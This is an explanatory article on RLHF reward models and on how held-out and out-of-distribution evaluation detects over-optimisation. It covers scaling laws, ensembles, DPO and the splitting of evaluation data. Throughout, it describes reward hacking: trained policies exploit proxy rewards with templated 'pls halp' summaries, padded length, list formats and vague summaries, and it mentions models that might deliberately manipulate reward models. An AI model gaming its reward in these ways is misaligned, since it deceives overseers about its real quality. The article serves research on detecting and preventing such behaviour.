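# Held-out and out-of-distribution human evaluation as a check on reward models

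## Reward models, policies and what it means to hold something out

Developers of language models often want a quality that no program can measure directly, such as a helpful answer or a faithful summary. In a common method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they train a second model to predict which answers people will prefer, then adjust the language model to score well on those predictions. Because training optimises heavily for the predicted score as a proxy for human judgement, a rising score is weak evidence that the answers have improved. Held-out evaluation checks the result with something not used in training, such as new prompts, new comparisons, new people or a different evaluator. Out-of-distribution evaluation goes further and uses prompts, responses or raters that differ in kind from those in the training data.

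### From comparisons to a trained policy

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI set out the pipeline in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), in a form that later work largely kept. Their task was to summarise Reddit posts, and they started with a language model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They sampled pairs of summaries of the same post and paid labellers to pick the better one, eventually collecting about 64,000 comparisons. They used these to train a reward model, a language model with a new output layer that returns a single number for a post and a summary. Finally, they had the fine-tuned model write summaries, scored each with the reward model, and used a reinforcement learning algorithm to make high-scoring summaries more likely. The model trained in this last stage is called the policy.

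In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the method from summaries to many kinds of instructions and called the resulting models InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote demonstrations and ranked responses. The reinforcement learning stage used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so only the reward model scored the responses.

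The reward model learns from a pairwise loss. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$, $y_w$ for the response the labeller chose and $y_l$ for the one the labeller rejected. For each comparison the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If one response scores one point higher than the other, the reward model predicts a 73% chance that a labeller picks it. The loss is 0.31 if the labeller does pick it. If the labeller picks the lower-scoring response, the loss is 1.31, and training raises that response's score relative to the other's. Equal scores mean a prediction of 50% and a loss of 0.69. The formula comes from the Bradley–Terry model of preference, the usual basis for reward models according to the RLHF Book, an online textbook by Nathan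 Lambert.

Only differences between scores matter, so a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself. Adding ten to every score changes nothing, which is why both OpenAI teams could shift their scores so that human-written outputs averaged zero. If the policy's answer to some prompt scored 0 before training and its new answer scores 2, the reward model predicts that a labeller would prefer the new one 88% of the time, but no labeller has yet compared the two.

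Training the policy on this score alone would let it drift anywhere the score happens to be high. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. The KL distance is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response has become. If a response is now 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty for that response is about 0.3 points of reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes $\beta$ as the control on this constraint, where smaller values let the policy move further from its starting point to increase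 reward.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, the KL penalty keeps the policy exploring instead of settling on one kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained. The second effect matters more here, since labellers' choices support the reward model's scores only for outputs like those. But the penalty limits how far the policy moves without testing whether the change is good, so a policy can stay within a small KL distance and still get worse.

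Best-of-n sampling also raises the score, but without changing the policy's parameters. The developer draws n responses to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger n optimizes more strongly against the reward model. Lambert points out that reinforcement learning usually covers a much greater KL distance than best-of-n does. A reward model that works with one method may therefore fail with the other.

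RLHF is now one of several training stages. Leading models go through many rounds of training, some of which use rewards based on checks that a program can run, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Language models also supply many of the comparisons that people used to make, though the RLHF Book reports that frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

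### Rewards from a judge and a rubric

A newer design does without the trained reward model. For each prompt there is a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, and a language model acting as judge decides which of them a response meets. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, defined the reward as the weighted fraction of criteria met:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j} w_j},$$

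where $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$ and $c_j$ is 1 if the judge finds it satisfied and 0 if not. Dividing by the total weight puts every prompt on the same scale, however long its rubric.

A rubric for a question about treating a minor burn might have three criteria, with the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave to essential, important and optional items: say to cool the burn under running water (1.0), explain when to see a doctor (0.7) and mention a loose, clean covering (0.3). An answer that mentions the water and the covering earns 1.3 out of 2.0, or 0.65. An answer that mentions only the water earns 0.5. An answer that explains when to see a doctor and recommends a covering but never mentions cooling the burn also earns 0.5, although most readers would call it much worse than the water-only answer. In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues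 (2026) object to summed points partly because different patterns of verdicts can earn the same reward.

Some rubrics give undesirable properties negative weights, and a response earns credit for avoiding them. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10, which produced their best results overall. They found fixed weights easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. The KL penalty often carries over unchanged. Shan and Shao (2026) present it as typical in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, but the training configuration in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has no KL term.

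A rubric is easier to inspect than a reward model because anyone can read it, but whether it is closer to human judgement depends on how it was written. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of their rubrics, using reference answers as a guide. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with criteria written by physicians, policies trained on such rubrics scored 35.9%, about the same as the 34.8% for policies trained on human-written ones. Policies trained on rubrics written without the reference answers scored 32.0%. The expert input in the reference answers evidently helped, but no person judged the responses the policy produced in training.

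The proxy reward is the score that training maximises, whether it comes from a reward model or a judge. When a judge grades with a rubric, the score can be wrong because the judge credits a criterion that the response does not meet, or because the rubric omits something that matters.

### Overfitting and over-optimisation

Goodhart's law, which comes from the economist Charles Goodhart's writing on British monetary policy, holds that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. For a proxy reward, the regularity is the link between high scores and good responses. That link may be strong among the responses that labellers compared, but training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including responses that score highly for reasons unrelated to quality. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that are no more helpful, and rare words repeated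 because an accident of the reward model's training makes them score well. Earning reward through behaviour the designers did not intend is called reward hacking.

This is different from overfitting, though the two are easy to confuse. A model overfits when it does well on its training examples and worse on new examples of the same task, by the same measure. Ouyang and colleagues had this problem with their reward model. To save time, they had labellers rank between four and nine responses at once, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per prompt. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, each response was used in several separate training updates, and a single pass through the data made the reward model overfit. They fixed this by treating all the pairs from one prompt as a single training item, and accuracy on validation comparisons improved considerably. Held-out comparisons were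 the right test because the measure itself, agreement with labellers, was not in doubt.

In over-optimisation, the proxy reward itself stops tracking quality. The policy earns more of it on new prompts as well as old ones, while the responses stop improving or get worse. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions, using a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, to supply the reward. They then scored the policies on test prompts held out of training. The weak judge's score rose sharply on those prompts too. A panel of three stronger judges, applying the same rubrics to the same responses, found much less improvement, and its score levelled off. An engineer who looked only at the proxy reward on new prompts would have concluded that the policies generalised well, and their ability to earn that reward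 did generalise.

Researchers do not always distinguish overfitting from over-optimisation. Stiennon and colleagues plotted labellers' preferences against the strength of optimisation and saw them rise and then fall. They wrote in the caption that the policy "overfits", although the curve is now a standard illustration of over-optimisation. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert firmly separates the two, treating over-optimisation as a problem of measurement and not of generalisation.

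That seems right for the policy but less clear for the reward model. The problem is partly that a trained policy writes responses unlike any that labellers compared, and a reward model that misjudges them has failed to generalise in the ordinary sense. Overfitting in the reward model can also contribute to later over-optimisation, since it leaves more errors that policy training can exploit. Fresh prompts scored with the same proxy reward can still reveal overfitting in the policy, but a developer needs a judgement from outside that reward to detect over-optimisation.

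### Four things to hold out

Held-out utility is the quality that developers care about, estimated with data, raters or evaluators that had no role in training. "Held out" can refer to prompts, comparisons, raters or evaluators, and a paper that holds out one of these does not necessarily hold out the others.

Held-out prompts can reveal that a policy has learned its training prompts instead of the general task, but they can't reveal faults in the reward, because the same reward still scores the responses. Ouyang and colleagues split their data by customer, so that no customer supplied both training and test prompts. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a smaller experiment with 402 prompts, a fifth of them in a validation set. The average rubric score on that set rose from 0.756 to 0.795 during training, but the set was also used to select the best checkpoint, which tends to inflate the result.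 A different model also graded newly generated responses, to test whether the result depended on the judge.

Held-out comparisons can show whether a reward model has memorised its training pairs, but not how it will score the responses of a policy trained against it. The held-out responses usually come from the same models as the training responses, not from a policy that has learned to exploit the reward model's errors. One remedy is to train a second reward model on comparisons withheld from the first, then use it to score the policy during training. Lambert describes a 2022 Anthropic experiment that did this with two halves of one preference dataset. The second model can catch errors specific to the first half of the data, but not errors caused by a bias present in both halves.

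Held-out raters judge the policy but contributed no training labels. They can reveal a fit to the habits of one group of labellers, but not mistakes that both groups share. If both groups mistake confidence for accuracy, for example, their agreement is not evidence of accuracy. The usefulness of the check therefore depends on how much the new raters differ from the training labellers. Ouyang and colleagues recruited their held-out labellers from the same vendors as the training labellers, but did not give them the screening test, and called the exercise an initial study.

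A held-out evaluator can be another reward model, a panel of judges or a person with different instructions. It can expose errors that only the training scorer makes, but not errors that both make or anything its own instructions omit. Mahmoud and colleagues used a panel of models from three companies, which they describe as a stronger reference, "not ground truth". The panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, so it could find criteria that the judge had wrongly credited but not criteria missing from the rubrics. To look for missing criteria, the researchers asked strong judges to compare responses without a rubric. Even when a strong judge had supplied the training reward, these judges preferred the model from before training, while judges with the rubric preferred the trained one.

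The same limit applies to experiments that use a large reward model as the reference and call its output the gold score. In *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured what is lost by optimising a learned reward model instead of the reference. They noted that their setup does not directly capture any mismatch between the reference labels and what people intend, and that this mismatch plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of specifying the right objective.

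## Why the proxy score and real quality separate under optimisation

Stiennon and colleagues tested how hard they could optimise a summarisation policy before the reward model stopped being a useful guide. They trained policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the coefficient on the KL penalty, and asked labellers to compare the policies' summaries with human-written reference summaries. With a coefficient of 0.10, the policy ended 3.8 nats from its starting point; with 0.07, it ended 9.4 nats away; and with 0.05, 19 nats away. The researchers also pushed one policy to 250 nats.

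Labellers judged that light optimisation improved the summaries. With further optimisation, their preference for the policies fell below what the reward model predicted, and then declined. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers' judgements.

Most samples from the policy at 250 nats follow one template, in which someone "stubbornly postponees" something, with three question marks in the middle and a plea such as "pls halp" at the end. In one sample, a "28yo dude" puts off taking up gymnastics, and in another, a landlord puts off repairing a broken fridge. Stiennon and colleagues remarked that the samples still gave the rough gist of each post. The pleas probably reflect a specific error in the reward. The researchers added "What should I do?" to reference summaries of posts from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people are not asking for advice,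 and a later reward model of the same size scored the summary with the added question higher about two times in three.

Scores other than learned reward models fail in this way too. Stiennon and colleagues also used best-of-n sampling to optimise ROUGE, an older metric that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Labellers' preference for the summaries peaked sooner than it did with the reward models, and at a much lower level.

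### A gold model in place of people

Placing a single point on such a curve takes many human comparisons, so in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the labellers with a model. They used the output of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold score. In each of 100,000 pairs of responses, they marked the one with the higher gold score as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Then they optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the responses with both the proxy and the gold model.

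Gold scores take little compute, so the researchers could measure the whole curve. They set the starting policy's average gold score to zero and scaled the scores to a variance of one, so a gold score of 1 is one standard deviation above that average. The gold score rose and then fell, as the labellers' preference had done, while the proxy reward kept rising.

The curves turned out to be simple functions of $d$, the square root of the KL distance from the starting policy:

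$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The first is for best-of-n and the second for reinforcement learning. Each method and each proxy has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ sets how fast the gold score climbs at first and $\beta$ how fast the gains erode. (This $\beta$ has nothing to do with the coefficient on the KL penalty.)

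Gao and colleagues found both formulas by trying different shapes, so the evidence for them is how well they predict. They settled on the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the gold scores for n up to 60,000. They were less satisfied with the formula for reinforcement learning near the starting point, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted worse.

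Both experiments used GPT-3 models, and their coefficients are only of historical interest. The rise and fall in real quality has recurred in later work, including with rubric rewards.

### Where the gold score peaks

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. It reaches zero at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta},$$

where the gold score is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. At twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

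With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, numbers invented for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when $d = 2.5$. The KL distance for best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which equals $2.5^2 = 6.25$ when n is about 1,400. A developer who draws more responses than that for each prompt spends more and gets worse answers. The gold score returns to zero at $d = 5$, which would take about 200 billion responses per prompt. In practice, cost would stop a developer long before best-of-n lost all its gains.

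For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta - \beta\log d$, which reaches zero at

$$d^* = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right).$$

The gold score at the peak is $\beta d^*$. It returns to zero at $e$ (about 2.7) times the peak distance, whatever the coefficients.

With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, again invented, the gold score peaks at about 1.8 near $d = 4.5$, or 20 nats. The gain falls to zero near $d = 12.2$, or 148 nats. Reinforcement learning can easily go that far, since the summarisation policy reached 250 nats. The position of the peak is very sensitive to the coefficients. If $\beta$ were 0.3, the peak would move from 20 nats to about 106. A developer with slightly wrong estimates could therefore stop far too early or far too late, which is a good reason to measure quality during training instead of relying on a formula.

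Reinforcement learning covers much more KL distance, both in improving a policy and in over-optimising it, so KL distance is a poor way to compare the two methods. Gao and colleagues found that the methods looked more alike when they plotted the gold score against the proxy reward. Stiennon and colleagues had seen something similar with human labellers, who rated the two methods' summaries about equally at the same average reward.

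### What moves the peak

Larger reward models were more robust to optimisation. Gao and colleagues kept the policy and the amount of data fixed and found that $\beta$ fell smoothly as the proxy grew, for both methods. In reinforcement learning, the same value of $\alpha$ fit every size of proxy, so a larger reward model mainly delayed and lessened the decline.

Training proxies on more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training four times on the same comparisons made no difference to it. The researchers could not find a simple formula for the effect of the amount of data.

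Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that best-of-n could reach grew in line with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This square root grows so slowly that going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40%. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, but the results for the two larger ones favoured the square root.

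They explain the pattern by comparing optimisation to picking the best of many random draws. The expected maximum of $m$ draws from a normal distribution grows roughly as $\sqrt{2\log m}$, and the comparisons limit how many candidates a developer can tell apart. Under their model, the KL distance a developer allows should grow only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, since a larger distance risks over-optimisation.

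Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that size had little effect on overoptimisation. The larger policy started with a better score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL distance, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are limited evidence, and both policies were weak by current standards. The researchers also warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the reward model.

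Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy reward at a given KL distance but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. The policy moved along the same gold-score curve and settled earlier, much as if training had been stopped early. A penalty can therefore keep a policy from going past the peak, but only if the developer can tell where the peak is. They cautioned that their finding might depend on their training settings.

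Another option is to replace the reward model along the way. Suppose a developer splits training into $k$ rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh comparisons before each. Every round then covers a distance of $d/k$, and adding up the rounds gives

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k).$$

The benefit is the last term, $\beta d \log k$. With the invented coefficients above, two rounds instead of one would add about 1.2 to the gold score at $d = 4.5$. This assumes that the coefficients stay the same and the distances add across rounds. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

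### Why noise is not enough to explain the fall

The simplest explanation for the gap is that reward models are noisy, and that choosing the highest scores means choosing lucky errors along with good responses. Gao and colleagues worked out what this would imply. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with a mean of zero. Then the expected gold score of a response with proxy reward $s$ is

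$$\mathbb{E}[\text{gold} \mid \text{proxy} = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. A response with a proxy reward of 2 has an expected gold score of 1, and one with a proxy reward of 4 has an expected gold score of 2. In this model, the gap between the two scores widens as optimisation continues, but quality never falls, so a developer who trains too long only wastes some effort.

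A fall in quality therefore needs another cause, and one candidate is a different kind of noise, in which errors are occasionally enormous. The highest scores then go mostly to ordinary responses with large errors in their favour, and average quality falls back towards its starting level. It cannot go below that level if the noise is symmetric, has a single peak and is independent of quality. The "pls halp" summaries are plainly worse than what the starting model wrote, so the error there must have been systematic.

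Gao and colleagues also thought that most of the decline came from systematic error on unfamiliar responses. In their example, longer answers are always better in the training comparisons. A reward model may then learn that longer is better without limit, and it will misjudge answers longer than any in its training data.

Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, used no learned reward model and rewarded a policy only for the number of words it wrote. Every 500 steps, they scored its answers to 805 prompts with a 34-billion-parameter gold model. The gold score rose for the first 1,000 to 1,500 steps and then fell steadily, while the reward for length kept rising. They point out that earlier work on length rewards had trained for at most 400 steps, which would have shown only the improvement. A penalty for repetition made the decline milder.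 When they also rewarded relevance to the question, the gold score rose much more reliably. The proxy had failed because it left out things that mattered, and those omissions lowered the gold score only after the policy had gained as much quality as it could from writing longer answers.

Optimisation also magnifies such errors. The policy that best satisfies the standard objective multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r/\lambda}$, up to a constant, where $r$ is its reward and $\lambda$ is the coefficient on the KL penalty. Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the reward model overrates one of two equally good responses by 0.3 points. Training then multiplies the overrated response's probability relative to the other by about 20. Doubling the error or halving $\lambda$ raises the factor to about 400. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz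 and colleagues (2026) proved more generally that the quality lost by optimising a proxy grows exponentially with the size of its errors and with the inverse of $\lambda$. Their result applies to a perfect optimiser, and they found that the usual training algorithms fall well short of one.

### Ensembles of reward models

If each reward model has its own errors, a developer can train several and distrust any score they disagree on. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using five reward models trained on the same data and differing only in their random seeds. They compared three ways to combine the scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance.

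In an invented example, four of five reward models give a response 0.5 and the fifth mistakenly gives it 6, while all five give another response 1. The averages are 1.6 and 1, so a policy trained on the average learns to write the first response. Using the lowest score instead favours the second response, by 1 to 0.5. A variance penalty with a weight of 0.5 also favours the second, because it lowers the first response's score to about −0.8.

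Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and, in some experiments, flipped a quarter of its labels to imitate disagreement among human labellers. In best-of-n sampling up to n = 12,500, neither the lowest score nor the variance penalty led to any over-optimisation, but the plain average did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the first two methods reduced over-optimisation, and adding a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) removed it. A single reward model needed a coefficient 20 times as large, and the resulting policy was noticeably worse.

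Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using real human preferences. They varied the random seed both when pretraining the underlying language model and when fine-tuning it on comparisons. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on held-out comparisons, but they disagreed about the responses that optimisation produced. They disagreed most when they came from different pretraining runs, and two such models picked a different best response out of 16 more than half the time.

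Ensembles of reward models from different pretraining runs worked better for the same reason. In best-of-n summarisation with the largest reward models, a still larger reward model scored the summary these ensembles chose above one from the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles that shared a pretraining run and 85.3% for single models.

Using an ensemble did not remove the errors that all its members shared. About 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the helpfulness comparisons were lists, but after training against the ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists. In summarisation, the policy's summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. When the policy was rewarded for factual consistency, it wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that can be wrong. In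 each case all the members moved in the same direction, so disagreement between them could not reveal the error.

A difference in label errors can reconcile the two studies. Coste and colleagues flipped labels at random, which creates errors with no common direction for a policy to exploit. Human preferences contain consistent biases, such as favouring longer answers, that every reward model trained on them can learn. Consistent with this reading, Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that a policy trained on a growing ensemble approaches one trained on the gold reward if the models' errors are unbiased, but that reward hacking persists if the models share errors. Ensembles are worth using to guard against errors specific to one training run, but they can't replace an outside check.

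### Methods without a reward model

Some methods skip the reward model. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the policy directly on the human comparisons. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured against the starting model. The policy never generates responses for a reward model to score, so there would seem to be no proxy for it to exploit.

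Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained summarisation policies of three sizes with DPO and two related methods. They used seven settings for how far the policy could move from the starting model, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting summaries with those in the dataset. Win rates rose with KL distance from the starting model, then fell. The policies with the most freedom to move often performed best after a quarter of one pass through the data. The largest model showed little or no decline under IPO, a variant of DPO that aims for a fixed margin between the two responses. Correcting for length did not eliminate the decline.

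Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with win rate in place of the gold score. An ordinary quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well, so these results give little reason to prefer the formula.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to how little the objective constrains the policy. The loss depends only on the probabilities of the responses in the dataset, so two policies that assign those responses the same probabilities have the same loss, even if one has become much more likely to write something bad that appears in no comparison. Unfamiliar responses cause problems here, as they do for a reward model, and there is no separate score to inspect.

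### A gold model is not a person

Nearly all of these curves use a gold model's scores instead of human ratings, so they cannot show errors that the gold model shares with the proxy. If both models score long answers too highly, extra length appears as real improvement in the results. Gao and colleagues listed correlation between reward models among the reasons their results might not transfer to real settings.

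Some evidence supports this concern. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their trained policies with two evaluators: a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the proxies, and PaLM 2, a general language model that had not seen those comparisons. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking. The policies' win rates, as judged by PaLM 2, fell as KL distance grew in some cases where the first evaluator's scores did not.

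For a policy that people will use, the peak may therefore come earlier than the peak measured with a gold model. The gold model is also least trustworthy at large KL distances, because nobody has checked its scores against human judgement on responses that far from its training data. Aouad and colleagues used a far larger gold model than Gao and colleagues did, but still left a test with human preferences to future work. The experiment by Stiennon and colleagues is small and old and gives no formula, but it used human judgements.

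## Keeping evaluation data out of reach of the reward model

Items in preference data are rarely independent, because one person writes many similar prompts and one prompt yields many comparisons. Setting aside a random tenth of the data before training, which would work for independent items, therefore leaves close relatives of the test items in the training set and makes the test score too high.

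### Splitting by user

Most of the prompts for InstructGPT came from customers trying earlier versions of the models in OpenAI's web interface. A customer building an advertising tool might submit the same instruction a hundred times with a different product description each time. If a random split sent 90 of these prompts to training and 10 to the test set, those 10 would mostly measure how well the model had learned one template. Ouyang and colleagues removed prompts that shared a long opening with another prompt, kept at most 200 prompts per user, and assigned each user's prompts entirely to the training, validation or test set.

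Each step handles duplicates that the other misses. Comparing openings misses templates that start with the variable part, such as a block of code followed by a question about its language, but splitting by user keeps all of a user's copies on one side. If two customers copy the same example from a tutorial, splitting by user can leave copies on both sides, but comparing openings catches most of these. According to the paper's appendix, the split is by organisation rather than by user, which would be stricter because colleagues often share templates.

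Grouping also affects how precise a test set is. The reward model's validation set had about 14,400 customer prompts, but with an average of 28 per customer, they came from only about 500 customers. The final test set had 3,196 prompts from nearly 1,800 customers. If scores on prompts from the same customer have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ prompts in groups of $m$ are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

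independent prompts. With $\rho = 0.1$, a value invented for illustration, the validation set is worth about 3,900 independent prompts and the test set about 3,000. The validation set is four and a half times as large but holds only about a third more information.

All the pairs from one prompt or conversation should also go on the same side of the split. Suppose a labeller ranks response A above B and B above C, and those two pairs go into training. The third pair, A above C, is then useless as a test, because any reward model that scores the first two correctly must also get the third right.

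Even a careful split within one source measures performance only on that source. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines Chatbot Arena, a public site where people write prompts and vote between two models' answers. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on data mixtures containing 0%, 30% or 70% Arena data. With GPT-4o as the judge, the model's win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on 500 Arena prompts rose with the share of Arena data, from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, fell slightly. Even newly collected prompts contain repeats. Of the prompts the researchers received from the site in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January.

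Ouyang and colleagues also tested InstructGPT on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. These prompts read less like instructions, but the results did not change significantly.

### Benchmark prompts in public datasets

Developers often add public preference datasets to their own, and the public data can contain benchmark prompts. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on about 80,000 public comparisons. One of the models ranked first on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. The benchmark's maintainers then warned that about 5,000 of the training prompts might overlap with the test prompts. They suspected that a Llama model that generated one of the datasets had been trained on the test prompts.

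The maintainers' script looks for runs of 7 to 13 consecutive words that appear in both datasets. It found matches for 673 RewardBench prompts in the Skywork data and for 800 in a widely used collection of 700,000 comparisons. Liu and colleagues removed the matching prompts from the main source of overlap and retrained their two models. Average scores rose from 92.5 to 93.1 for the smaller model and from 93.8 to 94.3 for the larger one. They suggest that many of the removed comparisons conflicted with the benchmark's preferences. Overlap in prompts is therefore a reason to distrust a score, but it does not show whether the score is too high or too low.

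Word matching can miss a copied maths problem if its numbers have changed. According to Lambert, models trained on such near-copies can improve on a benchmark even when reinforcement learning gives them random rewards. A check based on meaning may catch more of them. *RouteLLM* (2024), a project on choosing which model should answer a query, turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discarded any evaluation prompt whose similarity to a training prompt reached 0.95.

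Cleaning the preference data may not be enough, because a reward model usually starts as a pretrained language model, which may already have seen the test items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that some public base models, when shown a few examples from a benchmark, write out other test questions and their answers. It proposes marking every leaked item wrong and recomputing the score. A model with 80 of 100 items right, 15 of them leaked, would then score 65. The correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of the 15 anyway.

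New prompts are safer. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) used unreleased prompts from real conversations for about 70% of *RewardBench 2* and checked their prompts for overlap with twenty common evaluations. Leading reward models score about 20 points lower on it than on the original benchmark. Part of that drop comes from the format, which has four responses per prompt instead of two, so guessing earns 25% instead of 50%.

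### Letting the reward model choose

Even when test data is kept out of training, results can look better than they should if researchers use the reward model to choose which policy to test. Picking the highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints (saved versions of a model from different points in training) is a form of best-of-n sampling, and it favours checkpoints that the reward model overrates.

Ouyang and colleagues used reward model scores on validation data to choose their supervised model and the checkpoints of two baselines. They also used these scores to choose a prompt for GPT-3 from candidates that two of the authors had each spent an hour writing. With so few candidates, selecting this way probably had only a small effect. Their main results also came from human ratings on the test customers' prompts, which were not used in these choices.

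Meta's researchers relied on this method more heavily for *Llama 2* (2023). To save money, they compared the candidates in each round by the latest reward model's score and had people rate only the major versions. As a safeguard, they scored the policies with a more general reward model trained on open-source comparisons, and saw no divergence. But the main reward models were also trained partly on open-source comparisons, so they probably shared some data with the general one.

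Other evaluators were less favourable. The final model's win rate against ChatGPT was lower with GPT-4 as judge than with Meta's own reward models, though still above 60%. Human raters, using a different set of prompts, preferred the largest Llama 2 model 36% of the time and ChatGPT 32.5% of the time, and called the rest ties.

### A second reward model trained on the other half

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) ran the Anthropic experiment in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They split about 140,000 comparisons of a chat assistant's responses, covering helpfulness and harmlessness, into two halves. They trained a set of reward models on each half, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and called the two sets the train models and the test models.

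They then trained policies of the same seven sizes against the train models and scored each policy throughout training with all seven test models. In one series, every policy trained against the 52-billion-parameter train model, and in the other, each policy trained against a train model of its own size. Only differences between scores are meaningful, so they subtracted each reward model's average score on a shared set of held-out responses before comparing scores.

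In every case the train and test scores agreed closely at first and later diverged, with the test score lower. The researchers describe training as quite robust up to about 150,000 samples. Larger reward models were more robust. The two series used policies of the same sizes, so comparing them isolates the effect of the reward model. The policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model.

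A simple model shows what the gap between the two scores measures. Suppose each score is the sum of the policy's real gain in quality $q$, an error $s$ that both reward models share, and an error specific to one half of the data:

$$r_{\text{train}} = q + s + e_1, \qquad r_{\text{test}} = q + s + e_2.$$

Training pushes up $q$, $s$ and $e_1$, since all three raise the reward. It doesn't systematically push $e_2$ in either direction, so $e_2$ stays near zero on average. The gap between the scores is then about $e_1$, and the shared error cancels out.

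Suppose a policy's train score rises by 2.0, of which 1.0 comes from real quality, 0.6 from a preference for long answers that both halves share, and 0.4 from quirks of the first half. The test score rises by 1.6. The gap of 0.4 is a warning, but it accounts for less than half of the train score's overstatement, and a developer who trusts the test score still overestimates the gain in quality by 0.6.

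Bai and colleagues called the test inconclusive because the two reward models might fail in the same way. There was good reason to expect shared errors because they had split the comparisons rather than the crowdworkers, and when they reviewed the workforce, about 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. These workers often preferred responses with broken web links, and a random split would put that preference in both halves. The researchers capped responses at 32 tokens in these runs, so the policies had little room to exploit a preference for long answers.

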